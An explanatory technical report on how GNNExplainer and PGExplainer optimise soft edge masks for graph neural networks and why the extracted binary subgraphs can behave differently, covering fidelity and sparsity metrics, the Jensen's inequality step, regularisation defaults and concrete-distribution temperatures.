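# Soft edge masks in GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and their mismatch with binary subgraphs

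## Graph networks, edge masks and explanatory subgraphs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or the users of a website and their replies to one another. Researchers train GNNs to label single nodes, predict missing edges and classify whole graphs. A GNN's output does not include an explanation, so a number of methods try to explain its predictions afterwards.

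Two of these methods became common baselines. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that learns a weight for every edge of one input graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains a second network to produce the weights. Both methods use weights between 0 and 1 and run the GNN on the weighted graph during the search, then show the reader the highest-weighted edges as an unweighted subgraph. The GNN may respond differently to that subgraph than it did to the weighted graph.

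### Message passing

An n-by-n table, the adjacency matrix A, records which nodes are joined: A(u,v) is 1 if an edge runs between u and v, and 0 otherwise. Each node v also carries a list of numbers h(v). At the start this list holds the node's features (the type of atom, say), and the network then rewrites it layer by layer. Ying and colleagues break a layer into three steps:

- **Message.** For each edge the network computes a message from h(u) and h(v).
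- **Aggregate.** For each node v it combines the messages from v's neighbours into one list, M(v).
- **Update.** It computes the new h(v) from M(v) and the old h(v).

In the simplest case the message is just the neighbour's own list h(u), and the aggregation is a sum or a mean over all nodes u, where the zeros in A cancel everyone who is not a neighbour:

Sum: M(v) = Σ A(u,v) · h(u)

Mean: M(v) = Σ A(u,v) · h(u) ÷ Σ A(u,v)

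A typical update is W₁ · h(v) + W₂ · M(v), where the matrices W₁ and W₂ are learned in training. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for eight architectures, several of them similar to these two formulas. Its version of GraphSAGE uses the mean, while its GraphConv uses a sum in which each neighbour's contribution is multiplied by an edge weight, so an explainer can insert its own weight there. Two other architectures that recur in this literature are the graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many edges the two nodes have, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which passes a plain sum through a small neural network.

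After three such rounds, a node's list depends on everything up to three edges away. To classify a whole graph, the network combines the lists of all nodes into one by taking their sum, mean or maximum, a step called the readout, and then converts the result into class probabilities. For example, the GIN described in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) has three layers, the last of which produces two numbers for each node. The readout sums each number over all nodes, and a softmax function converts the two totals into probabilities.

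### Explaining one prediction

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are post-hoc methods: they start from a network whose training is over and whose parameters stay fixed. Their explanations are also instance-level, meaning that each one concerns a single prediction on a single input. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey whose taxonomy Longa and colleagues adopt, contrast this with model-level explanation, which looks for patterns that drive a class in general. An instance-level explanation in the present sense is a small set of edges from the input graph that is meant to account for the network's output. (GNNExplainer can select node features as well, but the mismatch between weighted and plain graphs concerns the edges.)

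Researchers often test such methods on data where they know, or assume they know, which edges are right. Luo and colleagues built one such dataset, BA-2motifs, from Barabási–Albert random graphs, which are grown by linking new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Each graph has either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached, and the network must classify each graph by which of the two it contains. Their paper gives the number of graphs as 800 in the text and 1,000 in a table; later studies use 1,000, with 25 nodes and about 25.5 edges each. The dataset is still used, for instance in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), although *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) calls it relatively easy for modern GNNs and reports a GIN with perfect test accuracy.

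MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and the usual reference explanation is the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use "MUTAG" for a set of 4,337 molecules, but *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a set of 188. Scores on "MUTAG" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

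Finding the best subgraph by running the network on every candidate is feasible for BA-2motifs, a toy problem, under a tight size limit, but soon becomes infeasible for larger graphs or looser limits. Each edge is either in or out, so a graph with m edges has 2^m candidates. A BA-2motifs graph with 25 edges has about 34 million, and at a thousand runs of the network per second, one explanation would take a little over nine hours. Luo and colleagues' edge count for the larger molecule set works out at about 31 bonds per molecule (their table seems to list each bond in both directions), and 2^31 candidates would take 25 days at the same speed. If the subgraph must have exactly six edges, a 25-edge graph has only 177,100 candidates, which would take three minutes, but a 100-edge graph has some 17 trillion subgraphs of ten edges. These calculations are this report's own.

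### Soft masks and binary masks

Both explainers relax the yes-or-no choice of edges by letting each edge have any weight between 0 and 1. They adjust the weights by gradient descent, the same technique that trains the network. A set of these weights, one per edge, is a soft mask. A binary mask, which many papers call a hard mask, contains only zeros and ones and so picks out a subgraph. The survey by Yuan and colleagues adds an intermediate type, the approximately discrete mask, whose entries are close to but not exactly 0 or 1, and classifies PGExplainer's masks as this type. Here they count as soft masks, because the network still runs on fractional weights.

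Binarisation turns a soft mask into a binary one, usually by threshold or top-k. A threshold keeps every edge above a fixed weight, while top-k keeps the k heaviest edges, whatever their weights. The example graph has five nodes and five edges, which form a triangle A–B–C with a tail from C to D to E. Its edge weights are invented. The last column shows what a very simple network would compute if every node started with the number 1 and summed its neighbours' numbers once, and the readout then added up the results.

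| | AB | BC | CA | CD | DE | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Soft mask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Threshold 0.5, or top-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Threshold 0.7, or top-2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two rules give the same result here only because of these particular weights. If the heaviest edge had a weight of 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 would return nothing, while top-3 would still return three edges. Top-k also requires choosing k. For the examples they draw, Luo and colleagues set it to the number of edges in the planted motif, and to 10 on MUTAG, but someone explaining a prediction on new data has no planted motif to base k on.

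Binarisation also excludes most subgraphs. The five-edge graph has 32, but thresholding this soft mask can yield only six: the empty one, AB, AB with BC, and so on down the ranking. If the best three-edge explanation were AB, BC and DE, no threshold would produce it.

### Three outputs

For any explained graph there are now three inputs on which one can run the frozen network. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the full graph, and write p(full), p(soft) and p(sub) for the probability it assigns to c on the full graph, on the soft-masked graph and on the extracted subgraph. The user of an explanation cares about the drop from the first to the third. That drop splits in two (own derivation):

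p(full) − p(sub) = [p(full) − p(soft)] + [p(soft) − p(sub)]

The right-hand side merely subtracts p(soft) and adds it back, so the equation holds for every network, graph and mask. Its second bracket is the soft-to-binary gap. Three invented cases show why it is worth keeping the brackets apart:

| Case | p(full) | p(soft) | p(sub) | Full to soft | Soft-to-binary gap | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
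| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.02 |

Cases 1 and 2 have the same total for different reasons. In case 2, the search never found a mask that preserved the prediction. In case 1, it found one, but binarising the mask lost the prediction. The explainer's objective does not measure this loss because it contains p(soft) but not p(sub). In case 3, by contrast, the weighted graph disturbs the network more than the subgraph does. Since gaps can be positive or negative, their average over many graphs can be near zero even when individual gaps are large. A study of the gap should therefore also report absolute values or count how often the predicted class changes.

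### Fidelity, sparsity and edge AUC

Most papers report only the total. With N graphs Gᵢ, extracted subgraphs Sᵢ, and p always the probability of the class predicted for the full graph, the two standard scores are:

Fidelity− = (1/N) Σ [p(Gᵢ) − p(Sᵢ)]

Fidelity+ = (1/N) Σ [p(Gᵢ) − p(Gᵢ without Sᵢ)]

Fidelity− is the average of the total drop described in the previous paragraphs. It measures how much the predicted probability falls when only the explanation is kept, so lower is better. Fidelity+ measures how much it falls when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. The signs in the names don't indicate whether the values are positive or negative. Fidelity− is negative when the subgraph alone makes the network more confident than the whole graph does. The survey by Yuan and colleagues defines both metrics on masks of zeros and ones, and its instructions for GNNExplainer are to binarise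 the mask first, by thresholding or ranking. It also gives a coarser version of each metric that uses changes in accuracy instead of probability.

An explainer can do well on one score and badly on the other. In the survey's experiments on BA-2motifs, with 70% of the graph left out of the explanation, PGExplainer had a Fidelity− of 0.02, much better than the 0.54 for a random choice. But its Fidelity+ was 0.11, much worse than the random choice's 0.49. These are early figures from a single architecture, a GCN, and researchers still disagree about whether such scores measure the explanation or the network's reaction to unfamiliar graphs. Longa and colleagues later ran twelve explainers on eight architectures and found GIN the hardest to explain and GCN the easiest, so a ranking obtained on a GCN may not hold for other architectures.

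Readers should check what a paper means by plain "fidelity". In the 2021 paper by Yuan and colleagues, which introduced a subgraph-search method called SubgraphX, the word stands for Fidelity+. The authors report 0.55 for SubgraphX and 0.19 for GNNExplainer on a sample of 50 molecules; anyone who took those numbers for Fidelity− would pick the wrong winner. Longa and colleagues use it for a family of scores. They binarise each mask at 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, average the drop over all of them to get "sufficiency" (the counterpart of Fidelity−) and "comprehensiveness" (the counterpart of Fidelity+), and for whole-graph tasks merge the two into one number:

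F1-fidelity = 2 · (1 − sufficiency) · comprehensiveness ÷ [(1 − sufficiency) + comprehensiveness]

That number is higher for masks that score well at every cut-off, so it is not comparable with a score at one fixed k. The edge masks are also converted to node masks before scoring, which again changes what is being scored. Methods also differ in how they "remove" part of a graph. When SubgraphX scores candidate subgraphs, it leaves the edges in place and sets the features of the excluded nodes to zero, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to structural change.

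Fidelity scores mean little without the size of the explanation, because a subgraph that keeps nearly everything will trivially preserve the prediction. Hence the third measure:

Sparsity = (1/N) Σ [1 − (edges in Sᵢ) ÷ (edges in Gᵢ)]

The survey describes sparsity in words as the fraction selected, but its formula gives the fraction left out, and papers follow the formula. Keeping three edges of five therefore gives a sparsity of 0.4. The survey recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity. On BA-2motifs, a sparsity of 0.7, counted in edges, leaves seven or eight edges, slightly more than the six in a house motif (own arithmetic).

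The last measure needs a known answer. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues treat the edges of the planted motif as positives, all other edges as negatives, and the weights in the soft mask as scores. The area under the ROC curve, here called edge AUC, then has a simple reading:

Edge AUC = probability that a random motif edge outweighs a random other edge, with ties counting half

If the triangle in the five-edge example is the motif, all six pairs of a triangle edge and a tail edge are in the right order, so the AUC is 1. Swapping the weights of CA and CD puts one pair in the wrong order and lowers the AUC to 5/6, or about 0.83. Longa and colleagues compute the same quantity over nodes and call it plausibility. The name is fair because the quantity compares the mask with what a person expects the network to use, and the network might reach the right class in some other way.

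Edge AUC depends only on the order of the weights and is computed without running the network, so a perfect AUC can occur with a soft-to-binary gap of any size. Dividing every weight in the example by ten leaves the AUC at 1, and top-3 still returns the triangle, but the readout on the soft-masked graph falls from 5.6 to 0.56.

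## GNNExplainer: optimising edge weights and then thresholding them

Ying and colleagues start by looking for a subgraph and, after several steps, end up computing on a weighted graph. Most of the steps are ordinary approximations, but one relies on an inequality that runs in the opposite direction to the one they state.

### From mutual information to a weighted graph

The aim is to find the subgraph that carries the most information about the network's prediction. Ying and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, H. It is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and largest when all classes are equally probable. Leaving node features aside, they look for the subgraph S that maximises

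MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

where Y is the prediction and H(Y | S) is the entropy of the network's output when it runs on S alone. The network is frozen, so H(Y) is the same for every S and drops out. What remains is a search, among subgraphs up to a size limit K, for the one on which the output has the lowest entropy.

A subgraph can have low entropy without supporting the predicted class. With two classes, the entropy is 0.056 whether the subgraph gives the predicted class a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, because the prediction is equally confident in both cases (own arithmetic). Ying and colleagues therefore also give a version that uses the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the class to be explained. This loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that the method minimises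 the cross-entropy in practice.

Since a graph has exponentially many subgraphs, Ying and colleagues replace the subgraph's binary adjacency matrix with a fractional one, A, which has an entry between 0 and 1 for every existing edge. They treat each entry as the probability that its edge is included, independently of every other edge, so A describes a probability distribution over subgraphs. (Their printed formula for this distribution multiplies only the entries of A. The full probability also needs a factor of one minus the entry for each edge left out.) The independence is a mean-field approximation. Suppose that either of two triangles would explain the prediction equally well. Independent edge probabilities can't represent a choice between one whole triangle and the other, and if all six edges have an entry of 0.5, a given triangle survives intact in only one draw out of eight (own example).

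With L(S) for the loss on a subgraph S, the goal is now to choose A so as to minimise the average loss over the subgraphs it generates:

Expected loss: average of L(S) over subgraphs S drawn from A

Computing this exactly would again require running the network on every subgraph. Ying and colleagues instead take the average inside the loss:

Relaxed loss: L(average of S) = L(A)

An edge that is kept with probability 0.4 has an average value of 0.4, so the average graph is the weighted graph A. The network then runs once on A instead of once on each of the 2^m subgraphs.

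To keep the weights between 0 and 1 without having to enforce it, the method stores an unrestricted number M(u,v) for each edge and passes it through the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−M), which turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values near 1. Gradient descent then minimises

−log p(A_full ⊙ sigmoid(M))

where A_full is the original adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. In the notation of the three outputs, this is −log p(soft). Finally, the method removes edges with low weights. The size limit K doesn't appear in the formula: a penalty on large masks stands in for it during the search, and K returns only when it is time to choose the threshold.

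### The direction of Jensen's inequality

Ying and colleagues justify the exchange of expected loss for relaxed loss by Jensen's inequality. They write that, if the loss is convex, the relaxed loss is an upper bound on the expected one. A convex function is one whose graph bends upwards, so that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. For such a function the value at the average is at most the average of the values:

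L(average of S) ≤ average of L(S)

The relaxed loss is therefore a lower bound. Duke University's spring 2023 course slides, *Pr 4 GNN and GNNExplainer*, repeat the term "upper bound", and He and colleagues restate the step without commenting on the direction of the bound.

A lower bound can be small while the expected loss stays large, whereas pushing down an upper bound would have forced the expected loss down. The analysis by He and colleagues includes a case where the loss is convex, a network with a single linear layer that sums over neighbours. Its loss is −log sigmoid(z), where z is the sum of the neighbours' contributions, each multiplied by its edge weight. Take a node with one edge, a contribution of 4 and a weight of 0.5. On the weighted graph, z is 2 and the loss is 0.13. In half the draws the edge is kept and the loss is 0.02; in the other half it is missing and the loss is 0.69.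 The average is 0.36, almost three times the relaxed value (own arithmetic).

Comparing the minima of the two losses doesn't require convexity (own derivation). The expected loss is an average over subgraphs, so its minimum is the loss of the single best subgraph, reached when the distribution always draws that subgraph. The relaxed loss is minimised over all weighted graphs, which include every subgraph, so its minimum is equal or lower. For any network, the minimum relaxed loss is therefore a lower bound on the loss of every subgraph, but even the best subgraph may not reach it.

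Ying and colleagues concede that the convexity assumption fails for neural networks, but say that in their experience, minimising the relaxed loss with regularisation often leads to a local minimum with a high-quality explanation. They don't compare the relaxed loss with the loss on sampled or extracted subgraphs, so the claim depends on how good the explanations look and how well they match planted motifs. A 2024 review, *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, lists as a key issue that retraining the mask can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. One would expect this if the loss had several local minima and the search started from random values.

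The inequality's wrong direction does no harm if every weight ends at exactly 0 or 1. Sampling edges with those probabilities always gives the same subgraph, which is also the average graph, so the two losses are equal. It therefore matters whether the optimisation ends near a binary mask.

### The size and entropy penalties

Ying and colleagues add penalties to the loss, two of which concern the edges. With w for the weight of an edge, the version in common use is

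Loss = −log p(soft) + α · (sum of all w) + β · (mean of H(w) over all edges)

H(w) = −w · log w − (1 − w) · log(1 − w)

The α term penalises large masks. The β term is the entropy of each edge's weight, treated as a probability. It is 0 for a weight of 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it favours nearly binary masks. Ying and colleagues give an α of 0.005 for all experiments and don't list a coefficient for the edge entropy. In the source code of PyTorch Geometric, a widely used graph-learning library, GNNExplainer defaults to α = 0.005 and β = 1.

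Other implementations use different coefficients. DIG, a library of graph-learning methods, sets both to 0.001, so its entropy coefficient is a thousandth of PyTorch Geometric's. HistoCartography, a toolkit for graphs built from tissue images, sets the entropy coefficient to 1 and the size coefficient to 0.05, but also multiplies the prediction loss by 10. Two experiments that both used "GNNExplainer with default settings" may therefore have regularised the mask by quite different amounts.

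The search starts with values of M close to 0, so the weights start close to 0.5. He and colleagues show that the size penalty pushes a weight down with the same force α whatever its value. The entropy penalty exerts no force at exactly 0.5, where H(w) peaks, but once a weight leaves 0.5, the penalty pushes it further in the same direction. The first step therefore depends on the prediction loss and the size penalty. If raising the weight lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.005 per unit of weight, the weight goes up. If it lowers the loss by only 0.003, the weight goes down, even though the edge helps the prediction.

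PyTorch Geometric sums the size penalty over edges but averages the entropy penalty, so their balance changes with graph size. The table shows how strongly the penalties push one weight under the library's defaults, excluding the prediction loss (own calculation from He and colleagues' derivatives). Negative values mean a push towards 0. A mask with 50 entries represents a graph with 25 undirected edges, each stored in both directions.

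| Weight | Size penalty | Entropy, 50 entries | Total, 50 entries | Entropy, 1,000 entries | Total, 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.044 | −0.049 | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| 0.4 | −0.005 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.000 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.005 | +0.008 | +0.003 | +0.000 | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | −0.005 | +0.044 | +0.039 | +0.002 | −0.003 |

On the small graph, the penalties together drive any weight above about 0.56 towards 1. On the large one, they push even a weight of 0.9 down, so an edge stays in the mask only while the prediction loss counteracts them. The library's documentation advises users to adjust the size coefficient to their data, but it mentions the average number of edges per node, not the total.

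One of He and colleagues' experiments isolates the size penalty. They built graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey, and trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Edges to grey nodes have almost no effect on the output, so without a penalty their weights would stay near 0.5. With an α of 0.001 and no entropy penalty at all, they went to zero. So did the edges that counted against the prediction, which means that the finished mask no longer distinguishes contrary evidence from irrelevant edges. (Running the explainer a second time with the other class as its target recovers the contrary evidence.)

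### How close the weights get to 0 or 1

He and colleagues also show when the best soft mask is binary anyway. For the single linear layer, the optimum keeps exactly those edges whose contribution to the predicted class is positive. For deeper networks, they prove only that an edge's best weight is 1 if the score of the predicted class rises throughout as the weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score falls throughout. In such cases GNNExplainer does little more than find the sign of each edge's gradient. In the red-and-blue experiment, its masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest. With a four-layer network on a different synthetic task, the similarity was 0.85.

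To see how often the condition holds, they lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted the gradients that changed sign. They did this for three architectures with one to five layers. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign when the task was to label nodes, but almost all did when it was to classify whole graphs, such as molecules. The guarantee is thus weakest for graph classification, the task in BA-2motifs and MUTAG.

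The direction of the sign change also matters (own derivation, for one edge with the others held fixed and a single change of sign). If the score rises at low weights and falls at high ones, a fractional weight scores better than either keeping or deleting the edge, so the search can settle there. If the score falls at low weights and rises at high ones, either keeping or deleting the edge is best, but gradient descent may end at the wrong one. He et al. found the second pattern more common in most networks, which favours nearly binary masks, though not necessarily the right ones.

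The search may also stop too early. Ying and colleagues and PyTorch Geometric both use Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales its steps so that a number with a constant gradient moves by about the learning rate each time, whatever the gradient's size. PyTorch Geometric takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A value of M that starts at 0 and always moves in the same direction will therefore end near 1 or −1, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.73 or 0.27. With the settings in the 2019 paper, up to 300 steps at 0.001, it would reach only 0.57 or 0.43. These are this report's rough estimates, since Adam's steps can be somewhat larger while a gradient is growing, and the random starting values add some spread. But they suggest that a default run ends well before the entropy penalty has pushed the weights close to 0 or 1. In the red-and-blue experiment, He and colleagues raised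 the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure that the search converged.

The sample GNNExplainer edge mask in the documentation of DGL, a graph-learning library, has values such as 0.2154, 0.8325, 0.7787 and 0.1735, which fall into two groups but are not close to 0 or 1. PyTorch Geometric's explainer also returns the sigmoid weights and leaves binarisation to the user.

### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic node-classification datasets. Two use random Barabási–Albert graphs with house-shaped motifs attached, and the other two use a binary tree with either six-node cycles or three-by-three grids attached. A node's label depends on its place in a motif, so the motif's edges are treated as the correct explanation.

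The GNNExplainer paper compares its method with two other ways of weighting edges. One takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix. The other uses the attention weights of a graph attention network, which computes a weight for each neighbour. The attention baseline required training a separate network, so it explains a different model from the one GNNExplainer explains.

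GNNExplainer did better by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the tree with grids, the hardest of the four. The paper's abstract calls the 43.0% a gain in "explanation accuracy", which here means the edge AUC of the soft weights. Ying and colleagues don't measure how the network responds to the subgraphs they extract, so their results don't show how large the soft-to-binary gap is. The advantage over gradients has also not held up well. In a summary of later comparisons, He and colleagues describe gradient-based maps as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods.

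Ying and colleagues used a threshold only to extract the subgraphs shown in the paper's figures. They chose the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least size K, and they included all tied edges. K was the true size of the motif on the synthetic data and 10 on the real data. Because the known answers were all connected, they then kept only the connected component that contained the explained node, or the largest component if the task was graph classification. An edge with a high weight could therefore be dropped from the explanation if its neighbouring edges had low weights.

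The example explanations look sensible. In MUTAG molecules, the method picked out a carbon ring as well as the reference groups NH₂ and NO₂. In Reddit question-and-answer threads, it found two or three users linked to many others, which Ying and colleagues interpret as a few experts answering many questions. But for a new prediction, there is no guarantee that the correct explanation is a connected subgraph.

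### The case for the method, and for reading the mask as a ranking

The plainest argument for GNNExplainer is that it takes less computation than testing every subgraph. Instead of running the network once per subgraph, it needs 100 to 300 runs in all, each with a backward pass for the gradients. Later researchers adopted soft masks for the same reason: *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls enumeration infeasible on large graphs and optimises a continuous mask instead. SubgraphX searches subgraphs selectively, but *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes the computation it requires as undesirably high. GNNExplainer can also require a lot of computation when there are many predictions to explain, because each needs its own optimisation. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a 2026 review, considers this prohibitive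 for pharmaceutical knowledge graphs, though it counts the method's ability to work on any trained GNN as a strength.

The method also adjusts all edge weights together. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only because it forms a cycle with another path. Deleting edges one at a time from the full graph can miss such dependencies. For example, if either of two edges is enough to support a prediction, removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged.

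Defenders of GNNExplainer can reply that the mismatch between weighted graph and subgraph doesn't matter. A chemist looking at a molecule with 31 bonds wants to know where to look first, and an ordering of the bonds is enough for that. The chemist never runs the network on the extracted piece, so its output there makes no difference. A ranking also doesn't require choosing a value of k, since the chemist can read it from the top and stop at any point. Many users do treat the mask as a ranking. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) treats a mask value as an edge's importance score and takes the k highest-scoring edges as the explanation. *Towards simplified graph neural networks for identifying cancer driver genes*, an application from 2025, interprets the values as the significance of links between genes before cutting them off at a threshold.

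This position is consistent, and edge AUC is the right test for it, but it gives up Ying and colleagues' original definition of an explanation as a subgraph on which the network still makes its prediction. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) keeps a definition of that kind, and a perfect edge ranking can fail its test of faithfulness. It defines an explanation as a binary mask, which is faithful if the network's output on the masked graph stays close to its output on the original, both for the node in question and for slightly altered copies of it.

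In practice, most users of a ranking cut it off somewhere, and the weights may not help them much in deciding where. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* objects that the mask "requires an arbitrary threshold". *RelEx* (2020), which introduced a competing explainer, says a good threshold can be hard to find because the learned values are close together.

Treating the mask as a ranking also conflicts with the entropy penalty. If the penalty succeeds, every edge ends near 0 or 1 and little order remains within the two groups. Even if it fails, the order may mean less than it seems to. He and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer is insensitive to the size of the gradients, and suggest that this may be why plain gradients outperform it on some real data. Adam's rescaling also suggests this insensitivity (own derivation). Two edges that help the prediction throughout the search, one strongly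 and one weakly, both rise by about the same amount at each step, so their random starting values can determine which finishes ahead. In PyTorch Geometric these values have a standard deviation of 0.28 for a graph of 25 nodes, compared with a total movement of about 1. A user who relies on the exact order should at least repeat the run with several random seeds and check which edges stay on top.

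## PGExplainer: sampling nearly binary edges from a learned distribution

GNNExplainer starts a new optimisation for every prediction and adjusts a separate weight for each edge. PGExplainer trains one small network on many graphs, and this network can then assign a weight to any edge. During training, PGExplainer adds random noise to the weights, so the GNN runs on a slightly different weighted graph each time. In theory the noisy weights can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, but with the settings Luo and colleagues published, they do not come nearly that close.

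### From node embeddings to edge probabilities

PGExplainer first runs the frozen GNN on the full graph to get an embedding for each node, which is the node's list of numbers after the last layer (20 numbers in the original experiments). For each edge, it joins the embeddings of the two end nodes and feeds them to a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The network outputs a single logit ω, whose sigmoid is the probability of keeping the edge. When the task is to label nodes, the input also includes the embedding of the node being explained, because an edge can matter for one node's label but not another's.

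PGExplainer uses the same network for every edge of every graph, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the size or number of graphs. For graph classification, the network has about 2,700 parameters (own arithmetic). Because the network is shared, two edges whose end nodes have the same embeddings must get the same logit (own derivation). In a symmetrical molecule with an NO₂ group at each end, PGExplainer rates both groups equally, whereas GNNExplainer's random starting values may favour one of them. If k is too small to include both groups, top-k selection has to break a tie.

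Luo and colleagues treat the explanation as a Gilbert random graph, in which each edge is present or absent independently of the others. GNNExplainer makes the same assumption, so neither method's distribution can represent correlations between edges. GNNExplainer averages the possible graphs and runs the GNN once on the average. PGExplainer draws K graphs, runs the GNN on each and averages the losses, so it doesn't need Jensen's inequality. However, it draws weighted graphs instead of subgraphs.

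### Softening the coin flip

A simple way to draw a binary edge is to pick a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, add the noise log u − log(1 − u) to ω, and keep the edge if the sum is positive. This keeps the edge with probability sigmoid(ω). But a small change in ω almost never changes whether the sum is positive, so this last step gives gradient descent no signal.

Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, solve this problem by putting a sigmoid in place of the yes-or-no step. PGExplainer uses their formula for the weight e of an edge:

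e = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + ω) ÷ τ)

The resulting weights follow the binary concrete distribution with temperature τ. If ω = 0 and the random draw is u = 0.7, the weight is 0.54 at a temperature of 5, 0.60 at 2, 0.70 at 1 and 0.9998 at 0.1 (own arithmetic). As the temperature falls to zero, the weight approaches a coin flip between 0 and 1. Rounding the weight gives that same coin flip at every temperature, because the temperature never changes which side of 0.5 the weight is on.

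The explainer's network then learns by gradient descent on a loss with three parts:

Loss = (1/K) Σ CE(full, sample k) + α · (sum of all e) + β · (mean of H(e))

CE(full, sample k) = −Σ p_full(c) · log p_k(c), summed over all classes c

The cross-entropy CE compares the GNN's output on the full graph with its output on the k-th sampled graph. It uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one. The other two parts are the size and entropy penalties from GNNExplainer, with α = 0.05 and β = 1 in the original experiments.

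The size term above follows the source code of DIG, which penalises the sampled weights and so makes the explanation smaller. Luo and colleagues write that they penalise the absolute values of the logits. Taken literally, this would pull every logit towards 0 and thus every probability towards 0.5, which would not make the explanation smaller (own derivation).

DIG also simplifies the loss. It draws one sample per graph in each pass over the data, uses only the predicted class, and sets α to 0.01 and the entropy coefficient β to 0.0005, which is 2,000 times smaller than the paper's value. An earlier release of DIG averaged the entropy over all pairs of nodes, including those without an edge. On a BA-2motifs graph, this would shrink the entropy term by another factor of about 12 (own arithmetic).

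### How binary the samples are

At a logit of 0, where keeping and dropping an edge are equally likely, the share of weights between 0.1 and 0.9 has a short formula (own derivation):

Share = (9^τ − 1) ÷ (9^τ + 1)

The table also includes the same share for a logit of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of keeping the edge. The last column uses the one-edge node from the Jensen's inequality example, where the loss was 0.13 on the average graph but 0.36 on average over the two subgraphs. All values were calculated for this report.

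| Temperature | Between 0.1 and 0.9, logit 0 | Between 0.1 and 0.9, logit 3 | Average loss, one-edge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.997% | 99.97% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 97.6% | 80.1% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 80% | 30.4% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| 0 (limit) | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |

Luo and colleagues lower the temperature from 5 to 2 over 30 epochs (passes over the data), and DIG lowers it from 5 to about 1 over 20 epochs. Both schedules stay in the upper part of the table, where an undecided edge nearly always has a fractional weight. Yuan and colleagues call these masks "approximately discrete", which fits the row for 0.1 but not the published settings.

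Training can partly compensate by producing larger logits, which the entropy penalty encourages, but the logits must be large. For half of an edge's samples to exceed 0.9, its logit must be 4.4 (a probability of 98.8%) at a temperature of 2, and 11 at a temperature of 5 (own arithmetic). The paper doesn't report how the sampled weights were distributed.

The last column also shows that PGExplainer keeps little of its advantage over GNNExplainer at high temperatures. It correctly averages the losses instead of the graphs, but at a temperature of 5 its samples are so alike that the result is about the same as averaging the graphs. The underlying issue, which Maddison and colleagues describe in general terms, is that the gradients are unbiased for the continuous problem but biased for the discrete one.

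They also warn against high temperatures. A relaxed variable that can take precise values between 0 and 1 can carry more than the one bit of information in a binary variable. Optimisation may then produce such in-between values, and performance suffers when the variable is made binary. They call this an integrality gap, and the soft-to-binary gap is closely related to it. For the binary case, their guideline is a temperature of at most 1, which rules out a density peak between 0 and 1 for any logit. Above 1, there is always such a peak because the density falls to zero at both ends (own derivation).

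Their experiment supports the warning. They trained a network with binary hidden units to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. At higher temperatures, the units tended towards intermediate values, and the discrete version of the network performed worse than the continuous one. PGExplainer's situation is slightly different because its GNN is frozen, while their whole network was being trained. They also call the guideline conservative and leave the best temperature to be found by experiment.

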